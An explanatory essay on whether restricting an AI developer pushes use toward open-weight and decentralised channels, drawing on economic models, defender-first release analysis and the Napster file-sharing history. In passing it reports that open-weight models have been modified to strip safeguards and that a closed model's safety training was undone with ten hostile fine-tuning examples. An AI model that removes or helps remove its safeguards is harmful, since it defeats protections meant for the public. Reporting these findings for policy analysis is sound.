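# Does restricting one AI developer push capabilities into open and decentralised channels?

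## What the displacement argument says

The displacement argument is that if a government orders a popular AI service offline, enough of its users will carry on elsewhere for the order to achieve little. Some users will give up the tasks they used it for, but others will switch to a competing company or download a model and run it on their own machines, where no company sees their requests and no official can switch the model off. On this argument, the order may even leave the authorities worse placed, because the alternatives are harder to supervise than the original service.

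The order in this example is a unilateral restriction, meaning a limit on developing or offering an AI system that binds one company, service or country while others remain free. A developer that holds a model back while its rivals carry on imposes such a limit on itself, and the argument then concerns the rivals' development work as well as users' habits. In both cases, displacement means use or development that moves to another channel because someone restricted the first. The main difficulty is showing that the restriction caused the move, since capabilities spread from their first developer to others with or without restrictions, a process known as diffusion. A rise in the use of downloadable models after a closure may be displacement, or it may be growth that would have happened anyway.

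### Closed and open-weight models

The AI models at issue consist of code and a very large set of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and as the product of very resource-intensive training. Anyone with a copy of a model and a powerful enough computer can run it.

A closed model is one that users can reach only through a service its developer can withdraw. The developer keeps the weights and runs the model on machines it controls, while users send requests through a website, an app or, from their own software, an application programming interface (API). This lets the developer record or block requests, suspend accounts, and fix a fault for every user at once. A government can also compel the developer to withdraw the service. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive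 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Fortune (2026) describe the June 2026 export-control directive that led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 for all its customers.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. An order to the developer may prevent further downloads, but nobody can recall the copies already made. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public repository for these models, can still delist a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes delisting as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. It is a weak barrier to motivated people, who can look for a copy saved or posted elsewhere.

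"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, and some forbid certain uses in the licence. These restrictions are hard to enforce. For example, Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

For an ordinary user, the distinction between the two kinds is less clear than the definitions suggest. The largest open-weight models need data-centre hardware, and somebody without it has to rent machines or use a company that hosts the model. A court can order that company to stop. Smaller models, or versions that store the weights at lower precision to save memory, can run on a home computer. So the model that is beyond the reach of enforcement is often weaker than the one the user lost.

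### Four steps

According to the displacement argument, demand for an AI service survives its closure, and substitutes exist or somebody can build them. Enforcement reaches only the operators it can identify, so the channels that survive are the ones hardest to reach. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives one of the fullest versions of this argument for AI. It argues mainly against restrictions on open-weight models, but the same reasoning applies to shutting down a closed service.

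It seems plausible that demand survives a restriction, since a programmer who loses access to a service still has the same deadline to meet. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is weaker support than it looks, because the figure counts every organisation that at least suspected some prohibited use. A ban that cut use by nine-tenths could produce the same figure as a ban that everyone ignored.

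*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace shift with their relative price and capability, which is how substitutes behave. But customers who switch over price may not be typical of those who would lose access if a closed service shut down. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models on one's own hardware, gives a better idea of why people choose or avoid local models. The forum's users value working offline, keeping sensitive data on their own machines and avoiding updates that change a model's behaviour without notice, and some deliberately look for models without safeguards. Shortcomings in convenience and performance limit adoption. These users chose local models while closed services were still available to them, so their choices are evidence of an existing preference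 for such models rather than of displacement.

Where no substitute exists, a rival may build one. Gomes gives the example of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 while under severe American restrictions on chip exports. The company claimed that the model could rival leading closed systems. The case shows that the restrictions failed to prevent a capable model, but not whether they delayed one. Followers often take a shortcut called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This complicates the argument somewhat, because a developer that withdraws its strongest model also withdraws the outputs that a follower would have trained on.

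The step about enforcement is the most obviously persuasive. A government can easily direct an order at a company with an office and a bank account, but not at somebody running a model file on a laptop. The result is limited enforcement, which reaches only some suppliers or users of a capability. Governments are most effective at a chokepoint, a stage of supply with so few providers that controlling them affects everyone downstream. Advanced AI chip manufacturing is the usual example, but copying files involves no such chokepoint.

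Enforcement therefore tends to leave the channels that are harder to shut down. By the time the courts had finished with Napster, for example, file-sharers had turned to networks without a central index. Gomes expects three changes where governments restrict access severely and provide no supervised alternative: informal use of prohibited tools ("shadow AI"), deeper dependence on foreign cloud companies, and a shift of demand to providers outside Western regulation. Only the informal use has much to do with decentralisation. A foreign cloud company is still a single company that can cut off access, though a different government has influence over it.

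### Three claims that often travel together

People who say a restriction "just pushes it underground" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Substitution is the claim that users move to other systems when one is restricted. This can be entirely true without harming the policy. If everyone leaves a badly supervised chatbot for a well supervised one, displacement is total, and the regulator should still count the result as a success.

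The decentralisation claim is that the new channel is harder to govern. This claim has solid technical grounds when the new channel is a downloaded model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that nobody can monitor such models centrally and that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Closed developers have tools that don't exist for downloaded models. Anthropic, for example, required 30-day retention of customers' Fable 5 data so that it could study attempts to get round the model's protections. But the difference is one of degree, because closed models can also be compromised. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of a closed OpenAI model with ten hostile training examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own customisation service,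 though OpenAI can close that service.

The futility claim is that total harm does not fall, and the backfire claim is that it rises. The POP Center, which publishes guides to crime prevention for police, calls displacement benign when the displaced crime does less harm than the original problem, and malign when it does more. If a closure drove many users to open models, the displacement could still be benign if those models were less capable or if the most harmful users were among those who gave up.

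Gomes moves between these claims. In his abstract, he writes that restrictions "may displace risks rather than reduce them", but he drops the "may" in his conclusion. Much of his evidence concerns the growth of open-weight models and the tools for running them, which diffusion alone would produce. He concedes that access limits, licensing and export controls can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. He also confines his thesis to restrictions without what he calls governed alternatives, such as monitored cloud access at subsidised prices. He expects these alternatives to keep a larger share of users where auditors can see them. If he is right, the extent of displacement depends partly on what a government offers alongside a restriction.

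### The rival claim

The main counterargument to the displacement argument is that, although some users get around restrictions, imperfect enforcement still determines how fast a capability spreads, what it costs to obtain and who ends up with it. A critic who shows only that some users got around a restriction is comparing it with a perfect one, when the relevant comparison is with no restriction.

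The case for restriction rests partly on friction and partly on time. People who would use a tool that takes one click may not bother if it takes twenty, so delisting a file can matter even though copies survive. The open-weight lag is the time it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed model's performance. During that lag, users who lose access to the closed models have to use weaker ones. The lag also contributes to the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when defenders can repair software or prepare in other ways. Restricting only one of several equally capable closed services gains little time, because the others already offer the same performance.

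*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical model of decisions to release or withhold weights, concludes that how much withholding improves safety depends on who has to wait longer for the capability and what they would have done with it in the meantime. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders do, withholding gives the attackers an advantage. If an attacker already has an adequate substitute, restricting another AI model does not take the capability away.

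The two positions are compatible in many cases, and much of the disagreement is about quantities. For example, most users of a service that was shut down could find another within a week, while the few capabilities that worried the government stayed out of general reach for a year.

### The displacement rate and a break-even example

The simplest of these quantities is the displacement rate. When a restriction removes some use, the displacement rate is the share of that use that reappears elsewhere.

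Suppose a closed service accounts for 100 units of use before it shuts down. Afterwards, 40 units move to another closed service, 25 move to open models and 35 stop, so the displacement rate is (40 + 25) / 100, or 65%. If each unit of use does 1 unit of harm on either closed service and *h* units on open models, total harm is 100 before the shutdown and 40 + 25*h* after it. The shutdown increases total harm only if 40 + 25*h* is greater than 100, which requires open-model use to be more than (100 − 40) / 25 = 2.4 times as harmful per unit as closed-service use.

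The threshold depends heavily on where the users go, even at the same displacement rate. All the figures below are also invented.

| To another closed service | To open models | Stops | Displacement rate | Closure backfires if *h* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 35 | 65% | 8.0 |
| 40 | 25 | 35 | 65% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 55 | 35 | 65% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |

A study that reports only how many users reappeared elsewhere therefore can't establish whether the closure backfired. The bottom row shows the case that the strongest versions of the argument assume, in which nobody stops and even slightly more harm per unit on open models makes the closure counterproductive.

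The arithmetic's weakest assumption is that every unit of use in the closed service is equally harmful. If 5 of the original 100 units did all the harm, the closure would eliminate that harm if those 5 stopped, but would not reduce it at all if they moved to open models and carried on as before. The calculation also leaves out the value of the legitimate work that stopped. And because it describes a single moment, a closure that postpones harm looks the same as one that has no effect.

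### How one could find out

Displacement is hard to measure because nobody observes what users would have done without the closure. Researchers can estimate the effect using a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some people and not others, such as a government blocking a service in one country while it stays available in a neighbouring one. The usual calculation, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in the affected group with the change in the unaffected group over the same period. If open-model downloads rose by 30% in the country with the block and by 20% in its neighbour, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points, provided that downloads would have grown at the same rate in both countries without the block.

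Downloaded models leave few traces, which limits even a well-designed comparison. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists the difficulty of tracking their real-world spread and use among the field's unsolved problems. A user who disappears from the records may have stopped using AI models, or may have moved to the open or decentralised channels the argument describes.

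Researchers have studied the question in several ways. Formal models show which quantities matter and in what direction, but don't supply their values. Historical cases such as file sharing and encryption cover long periods, but they can't show what would have happened without the restrictions. Studies of what followed when police and courts closed websites, darknet markets and attack-for-hire services measure displacement, though for goods other than AI. Natural experiments with AI services provide the most direct evidence. Studies of open-model platforms describe users and their activity, usually without showing where the users came from, and measurements of the open-weight lag indicate how good a substitute a displaced user would find. Case reports cover what governments and companies have tried, from controls on chips and weights to developers pausing alone, but most lack a comparison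 case.

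## Formal models of displacement and delay

The formal models below derive consequences from assumptions written as equations. None measures displacement. They are useful mainly because the outcome depends on several quantities, and people tend to argue from only one, usually how quickly substitutes appear.

### Falling costs and the spread of capabilities

Any estimate of displacement needs a baseline for how fast a capability would spread without restrictions. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple one, in which an AI model's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computing power for training and how efficiently that money turns into performance. Efficiency improves over time because chips get cheaper and researchers find algorithms that need fewer operations.

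This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year. So while other actors catch up to earlier levels of performance, the largest spenders move ahead and usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

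The paper's curves are conceptual, but the historical rates it cites allow a rough calculation. AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and the computation needed for a fixed level of image classification halved about every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of a given performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A developer with half the leader's budget would match the leader's current performance in about six and a half months, and one with a tenth of the budget in about 22 months.

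By the same arithmetic, if the leader pauses unilaterally and nobody else changes course, the next capability appears when the next-largest spender can afford it. The delay is long if the leader was spending ten times as much as anyone else, and close to zero if a rival was spending the same amount. Pilz and colleagues expect even a collective pause to work only while few actors have access to the capability, because the access effect keeps increasing that number.

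These results depend on three simplifying assumptions: each actor's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and actors can use only the AI models they have trained themselves. The paper relaxes all three. Leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others and now keep many of their algorithmic advances secret, which lengthens their lead. The third assumption matters most for displacement, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, others no longer have to wait until they can afford to train an equivalent. A performance ceiling also shortens the lead, since followers catch up on any task where the leaders can no longer improve much.

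In this account, capabilities reach smaller actors whether or not a developer is restricted, after an interval that Pilz and colleagues call the critical period. This interval corresponds to the adaptation buffer.

### Who waits longest for a substitute

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey asks whom a laboratory would delay by withholding a model it already has that is useful for both attack and defence, with cybersecurity as the main example. He distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or turn to a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries misuse whatever is easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many software maintainers and organisations that protect their own systems, often without much money or expertise.

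The laboratory chooses among four policies:

- controlled access, through a hosted or gated service;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and public release follows;
- immediate release of the weights with default safeguards, which a skilled user can remove;
- immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions.

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey gives these waiting times an exponential distribution, so the chance of finding a substitute in the next month is the same however long the search has already lasted. Adversaries find substitutes at rate *s* and defenders at rate *d*, which makes their average waits 1/*s* and 1/*d* years. In the baseline case, *s* is 0.95 and *d* is 0.70, so the average wait is a little over a year for adversaries and about 17 months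 for defenders. These values, like all the others in the paper, are illustrative.

The probability that adversaries have a substitute after *t* years is 1 − exp(−*st*). At the baseline rates, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have one after a year. To compare access over the whole future, Commey discounts later access at a rate *r*, which he sets at 0.35, so that access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today. The discounted time that adversaries spend with the capability is then

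*s* / [*r*(*s* + *r*)]

and the expression for defenders has *d* in place of *s*. Because the expression increases with the rate, adversaries get more access than defenders under restriction exactly when *s* is greater than *d*.

This nearly restates the assumption, since whoever finds a substitute sooner has it for longer. Commey himself calls the analytic results elementary. Their value is in identifying what to measure, which is the time each group needs to find an adequate substitute rather than the date when a comparable model appears.

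The fact that adversaries are the faster group is not enough to justify releasing a model. At the baseline rates, adversaries have 2.09 discounted years of access under restriction and defenders have 1.90, whereas both groups would have 2.86 if everyone could use the published weights at once. Restriction therefore reduces defenders' access by 0.95 discounted years and adversaries' by 0.77. Whether restriction is better than release depends on how much harm an adversary does with a year of access and how much a defender prevents.

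The released model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (*s* = 2, *d* = 0.5) but gain five times as much from the capability. After a year, release has added 5 × exp(−2), or 0.68 units of capability, to the adversaries and exp(−0.5), or 0.61, to the defenders. The adversaries gain more from release even though most of them would have had a substitute anyway.

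Opportunistic adversaries barely search for substitutes, so restriction keeps the capability from nearly all of them, while release gives it to them in full. Release may also cause irreversible losses, because nobody can recall the weights. In a simplified version of the model, Commey shows that there can be a single threshold for *s*, with controlled access better below it and open release better above it. But with enough opportunistic misuse, or a large enough irreversible loss, control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. If the other benefits of open release are large enough, it is better even when those adversaries find none.

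Commey assumes that adversaries' and defenders' waiting times for a substitute are independent, which rules out events that supply both groups at once. This assumption matters particularly for the displacement argument because the most discussed route to a substitute, a rival's publication of an open-weight model, supplies both at once. If most substitutes arrive that way, adversaries and defenders get them on the same day, and any difference between the groups comes from theft, intermediaries and the ability to put a model to use.

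The other assumption is that the rates don't respond to the restriction. Adversaries and defenders choose how hard to search, but no rival developer builds or publishes a model because somebody withheld this one. The equations therefore describe diffusion around a restriction, but not the step in the displacement argument where a closure creates demand that a new supplier meets. Commey leaves for future work a version in which the effort to obtain substitutes responds to the intensity of restriction.

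### A head start for defenders

The defender-first window is an attempt to keep the benefits of release while denying adversaries an equal start. It creates an exclusive head start only if the selected defenders have put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate *m*, adversaries find substitutes at rate *s* and the window lasts *t* years, the probability of this is

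*m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*)*t*)).

The fraction is the probability that defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The rest of the formula is the probability that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

With Commey's baseline of *m* = 2.5, defenders take 4.8 months on average to deploy. For a six-month window (*t* = 0.5) and *s* = 0.95, the fraction is 0.72 and the time factor is 0.82, so the probability is about 0.60. If adversaries need only 5.5 months on average to find a substitute, *s* is 12/5.5, or 2.18, and the probability falls to about 0.48. The table extends the calculation to other windows and to defenders who deploy twice as fast.

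| Defenders' rate *m* | Adversaries' rate *s* | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 2.5 | 2.18 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 5.0 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 5.0 | 2.18 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Extending the window does little when substitutes arrive quickly. In the second row, doubling the window from six months to a year raises the probability from 0.48 to 0.53, while doubling the speed of deployment and keeping the six-month window raises it to 0.68. Commey gives a more extreme case, with slow defenders (*m* = 0.5) and fast adversaries (*s* = 4), in which a one-year window works about 11% of the time and an unlimited one would hardly do better.

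The 5.5-month figure is the midpoint of the four-to-seven-month lag that the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 for open-weight models on cybersecurity tasks. It is convenient for trying out the formula but a poor estimate of *s*, and Commey warns against equating the two. An adversary who steals weights or buys access through an intermediary doesn't have to wait for an open release, while one who lacks the hardware or skill may need months after the release.

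The formula also describes a single representative deployment. The selected defenders may look after only a small part of the software in use, so a probability of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of vulnerable systems are safe. The formula leaves out faulty fixes and leaks from the people who received early access.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, reach a more confident conclusion about early access for defenders. They model a race between defenders and attackers over software flaws. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit. Once the defender has shipped a patch, the attacker can work backwards from that instead. The chance of success at each step depends on the AI model that side is using.

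Releasing a new AI model to the attacker and the defender at the same time speeds up both, but the attacker still has the shorter path. The same is true if the laboratory withholds the model from everyone, which keeps both sides on the previous generation. Only releasing it to the defender first gives the defender an advantage, and Landolt and colleagues find that this is the laboratory's best choice across the range of capabilities they try. Their capability estimates have a weak basis, because they come from polling a panel of language models.

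The stronger conclusion comes largely from the assumption that the laboratory's release policy determines the attacker's capability. In their game, an attacker without the new model stays a generation behind until the laboratory releases it. The displacement argument contradicts this assumption. Commey lets the attacker find a substitute elsewhere, and the head start from a window then shrinks towards zero as *s* increases.

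### Which policy comes out ahead

Commey compares all four policies by adding up their benefits and harms in a computer model. At the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does best, slightly ahead of releasing safeguarded weights immediately. Controlled access comes third, and minimally restricted release comes last by a wide margin. The 1.72-year figure is close to the two-year maximum that Commey imposed, so it is not a recommendation for how long the window should be.

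Because the baseline values are illustrative, Commey also ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, spread across ranges he chose. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested and would change with different ranges, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right.

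He shows this by repeating the exercise with narrower and wider ranges. Adversaries find substitutes at between 0.6 and 2.2 times the defenders' rate in the narrow version, and at between 0.15 and 4 times in the wide one. The ranges for the other inputs also narrow and widen. Controlled access does best in 7.7% of the narrow cases and 32.3% of the wide ones. Safeguarded weights still do best most often in the wide version, but only just, at 33.4%. The same equations therefore give much more support for control to someone who thinks very severe misuse is possible than to someone who rules it out.

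The results within the main set of 2,048 are more informative, because they show which inputs matter. Controlled access does best less often when adversaries can substitute faster, as the displacement argument predicts. It does best in 25.3% of cases in the slowest quarter of the range for substitution speed and 12.9% in the fastest. But that share changes much more with opportunistic misuse, rising from 2.5% in the lowest quarter to 38.2% in the highest. It falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the general benefits of wider access increase. An argument about release based only on how soon a determined state could find a substitute leaves out inputs that matter at least as much.

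Safeguarded weights do so well partly because of what Commey assumes about safeguards. He assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove them, but that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse in the baseline case and reduce the model's defensive value to legitimate users by 13%. If safeguards on published weights deterred hardly anyone, perhaps because somebody soon posted a version without them, releasing safeguarded weights would lose most of its advantage over minimally restricted release. His ranges for deterrence go no lower than 30% in the main set and 10% in the wide set.

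### Enforcement when demand is steady

In Commey's model, an adversary either has a substitute or doesn't. Economists who study illegal goods usually treat access as a matter of price, which allows for people who could get round a restriction but decide it isn't worth the trouble. In *The Market for Illegal Goods*, Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) analyse what happens when a government punishes suppliers of a good people still want, using drugs as their example.

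In their basic model, suppliers compete until they make no profit on average, so the price equals the cost of supply. Enforcement raises that cost through confiscation, punishment and the expense of hiding. The effect on use then depends on the elasticity of demand, written ε, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. It is a negative number. When enforcement raises costs by a small percentage Δc, use changes by ε × Δc and total spending by

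(1 + ε) × Δc.

The authors put the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs at around −0.5, though they note that no reliable estimates exist. At that value, enforcement that raises costs by 10% reduces use by about 5% and increases total spending by about 5%. Since suppliers' revenue equals their costs, the extra money goes into production, smuggling and evasion, so the underground industry grows even as consumption falls.

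The underground industry grows, as critics of restriction predict, but use falls, as supporters expect, even if enforcement does not catch everyone. Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on how harmful the remaining use is. With an elasticity of −0.5, Becker and colleagues calculate that a war on drugs makes sense only if the harm drug use does to others is more than twice its value to users. The condition is this strict because the cost of supply rises as use falls.

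The suppliers change too. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, most legal producers left the business, and companies better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. This resembles the claim that enforcement pushes AI use towards channels that are harder to govern. Becker and colleagues add that the new suppliers were presumably less efficient at making alcohol, or they would already have dominated the legal market. By the same reasoning, a user who leaves a closed AI service for one that is good at avoiding regulators would probably get a worse service or pay more.

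They compare prohibition with a tax on legal sales. Suppose enforcement would raise the underground price to $10. A government can keep that level of enforcement against untaxed sellers and set a tax that makes the legal product cost slightly less than $10. Buyers then have no reason to go underground, and the government collects revenue while spending less on punishment. A higher tax can reduce consumption further if the government also raises the expected punishment for underground sellers. The proof assumes that the government can set punishments as it likes and that illegality alone doesn't reduce demand much. Gomes's proposal for supervised alternatives to restricted AI models similarly works by keeping a legal channel more attractive than the illegal one.

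The comparison with drugs fails in a few respects. Enforcement raises the cost of every drug sale because a dealer has to obtain every gram, but copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. Enforcement against an open-weight model works mostly by raising the price of hardware and hosting and by placing burdens on the user, such as inconvenience or the risk of punishment, which Becker and colleagues treat separately from price. Demand for AI in general may be as steady as demand for drugs, but demand for a single service is unlikely to be when users can easily switch to similar ones. A restriction on one company can therefore greatly reduce the use of its service while barely reducing the overall use of AI.

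### Rules that change what developers publish

In the formal models discussed so far, the restricted developer can do little except comply. But a developer can also respond by changing how open its AI model is, which directly affects the supply of open models. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies rules like those in the EU AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties. Such rules apply to every developer, but they are stricter for closed models than for open ones.

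The model has two players, a general-purpose developer and a specialist company. The developer chooses how open to make its AI model, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public). The specialist then adapts the AI model for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. The regulator sets a threshold θ for what counts as open and a penalty *p* that the developer pays if its AI model falls below that threshold. The penalty represents the cost of the duties from which open models are exempt.

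The developer meets the threshold if the penalty exceeds what it would lose by opening up. With slightly rearranged notation, that loss is

θ × [(δ − ε − *c*) × *a*₁ + *a*₀].

Here, *a*₀ is the model's performance before the specialist adapts it and *a*₁ is its performance afterwards. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue from a closed model, gains ε in reputation from openness (this ε is unrelated to the elasticity above), and avoids a hosting cost *c* when users run the model themselves. The term *a*₀ appears on its own because Qiu and colleagues assume that a more capable model costs more to document and release safely.

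If θ and δ are both 0.5, ε is 0.1, *c* is 0.01 and both performance levels are 1, the developer opens its model when the penalty exceeds about 0.70. If both performance levels are 5, the penalty has to exceed about 3.5. The developer of a strong model has more revenue to protect than the developer of a weak one, so it will often prefer to keep its model closed and pay the penalty. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the developer may leave the market.

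This suggests that rules which burden closed models and exempt open ones could increase the supply of open models, but mostly less capable ones. A regulator worried about the strongest capabilities might find that acceptable. The result depends on the assumption that revenue from a closed model grows with its performance, and that a developer who opens the model gives up that revenue for little more than reputation. A company that publishes weights to sell cloud services, or to undercut a competitor, would have other reasons to open a strong model.

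*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic model of the same decision, also supports the link between performance and secrecy. In it, a larger lead over open alternatives favours keeping a company's model closed. If that is right, a restriction that stopped a leading developer from improving its model while open rivals continued would gradually remove its reason for staying closed, and it might then publish weights it would otherwise have kept private. The effect would be small if the restriction also covered publication, or if the developer's lead was large enough to survive a pause.

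Qiu and colleagues include no competing developer in their model, and they treat greater openness as generally beneficial, without separately accounting for harm from misuse. Their results therefore apply to what a regulated developer would publish, but not to where its customers would go if it withdrew.

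## Two historical cases: Napster and encryption export controls

Commey's model of withholding leaves out the step where a closure leads someone to build a replacement. People who think this step is common usually cite two American restrictions. In 2001, court orders took the music-sharing service Napster offline, and file-sharing continued on networks that were harder to close. Through the 1990s, the US government limited exports of strong encryption, and programmers abroad wrote their own. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. The two cases also provide considerable evidence for the opposing view, particularly in the behaviour of ordinary users who took whatever was easiest.

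### What the court could reach

Napster appeared in June 1999. It let people copy songs from one another's computers, and the way it did so decided the court case. A user put song files in a folder, and Napster's software sent the names of the files, but not the files themselves, to the company's servers. When somebody typed in a song title, the servers searched the names listed by everyone then online and sent back the internet address of a computer with a match. The song then travelled directly from one user's computer to the other's.

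Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, explains Napster's design as a response to problems with websites that stored the songs themselves. Each site held all its infringing copies in one place and slowed down as it became popular. Napster left the songs on users' disks but kept the index on its own servers, because central searching was fast and still worked with tens of millions of users.

The record companies sued Napster in December 1999. On 26 July 2000, a district court ordered Napster to stop helping users copy the companies' music. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order while it considered the case. In *A&M Records v. Napster*, decided on 12 February 2001, it held that the companies would probably win on two grounds. The first was contributory infringement, which requires that a defendant know of the infringement and materially contribute to it. The record industry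 had notified Napster of more than 12,000 infringing files, and some were still available. The second was vicarious infringement, which requires the ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it. Napster could search its index and bar any user, and its future revenue depended on attracting more users.

The court also narrowed the order. Napster would be liable for contributory infringement only if it had reasonable knowledge of specific infringing files, knew or should have known they were available on its system, and failed to act. The judges refused to hold it liable merely because people could use file-sharing software to infringe, since the Supreme Court had protected video recorder makers on that point in 1984. Napster's liability therefore came from the control it had kept, and designers could use the opinion to identify which functions to give up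 to avoid similar liability.

Napster tried to filter out the listed songs, went offline in July 2001 and later filed for bankruptcy.

### What each successor removed

Gnutella was already available, as two programmers at a subsidiary of the internet company AOL had released it in March 2000, while the Napster case was still in progress. AOL cancelled the project, but open-source developers continued it. Gnutella had no central index and no owner. A computer sent its search to a few neighbours, which passed it on to theirs. If each computer had four neighbours and a search travelled seven steps, it could reach 4 × (1 + 3 + 9 + … + 729), or 4,372 computers. Thousands of computers might therefore have to process a single search, whereas Napster could answer the same request from its own servers.

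The programs on the FastTrack network, of which Kazaa was the best known, were only partly decentralised. Computers with fast connections, called superpeers, handled most of the work for slower ones, but a central server still registered users and logged them in. The companies also spread their operations across jurisdictions. Wu notes that Kazaa's parent company was incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law, while Grokster kept its servers on the Caribbean island of Nevis.

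BitTorrent, which Bram Cohen released in 2001, splits a file into pieces that downloaders trade. Downloaders originally used a server called a tracker to find others who had the file. From 2005, a trackerless version spread that information across users' own computers. BitTorrent had no search function, so most people found files through websites that listed them.

| System | Where the files were | What located them | What a court could still reach |
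|---|---|---|---|
| Song websites | The site's servers | The site | The site, with all its copies |
| Napster | Users' computers | Napster's index | The index |
| Gnutella | Users' computers | Users' computers | Sites offering the software, individual users |
| FastTrack | Users' computers | Superpeers, with a central login server | Software companies, individual users |
| BitTorrent | Users' computers | Trackers and listing websites | Trackers, listing websites, individual users |
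| Trackerless BitTorrent | Users' computers | Users' computers and listing websites | Listing websites, individual users |

The networks in the table did not become steadily more decentralised. Gnutella in 2000 was less centralised than the networks that overtook it, and BitTorrent went back to using websites that listed files, because people wanted to be able to find them. Wu's explanation is that each intermediary a designer removes leaves one fewer target for a lawsuit, but also makes the network slower, less stable and easier to sabotage with fake files. About 58 file-sharing programs came out between 1999 and 2002, and by his count only four or five had lasting success.

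### Where Napster's users went

The most direct sign of displacement came a year before Napster closed. The court order of July 2000 led thousands of its users to try to move to Gnutella, a decentralised substitute, but it could not cope with them and crashed, staying unusable for more than a month. Later versions of Gnutella copied the superpeer design, but Wu reports that the network still averaged only about 160,000 computers in July 2002. FastTrack had between two and four million users online at a time that summer.

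Use of Napster fell as it removed songs. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002) describes a feedback loop in which a smaller library attracts fewer users, who bring fewer files. The same loop helps a successor once it has enough users, which may be why people moved to a few large networks rather than spreading across dozens of small ones.

The volume of copying recovered quickly. Webnoize, a research firm that tracked the networks, estimated that people downloaded about 2.8 billion files through Napster in February 2001, its peak month. In August, after Napster had gone offline, it estimated that people downloaded about 3 billion through the four leading alternatives. This looks like complete displacement within six months and is probably the best single number in favour of the argument.

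The comparison between February and August is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The August figure includes video and software as well as music, and some of those networks already had users in February. File-sharing was also growing quickly as more homes got broadband. If downloads would otherwise have grown by half, to 4.2 billion, then 3 billion would be a reduction of more than a quarter. Nobody knows what the growth would have been. In *Could AI music be the industry's next Napster moment?* (2025), Vázquez gives a much larger figure of 80 million users before the shutdown, but that is a cumulative total, which can't be compared with a count of people online at one moment.

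### Suing the software companies, then the users

The record and film companies next sued the businesses behind FastTrack. In April 2003, a district judge ruled for Grokster and for StreamCast, the company behind a program called Morpheus. He found that if either company shut down its computers, users could go on sharing files "with little or no interruption". The redesign had worked as a legal defence, but Wu doubted that the ruling would survive, because file-sharing looked more like a replacement for sales than video recorders had.

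The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). It held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps. The companies had courted former Napster users and made no effort to filter infringing files. Because a company's intentions now mattered as well as its architecture, giving up control was no longer a sure way to avoid liability. Grokster closed that November. But Zittrain judged in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) that the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software. The court could punish a business for how it had promoted a program, but people already had copies on their computers.

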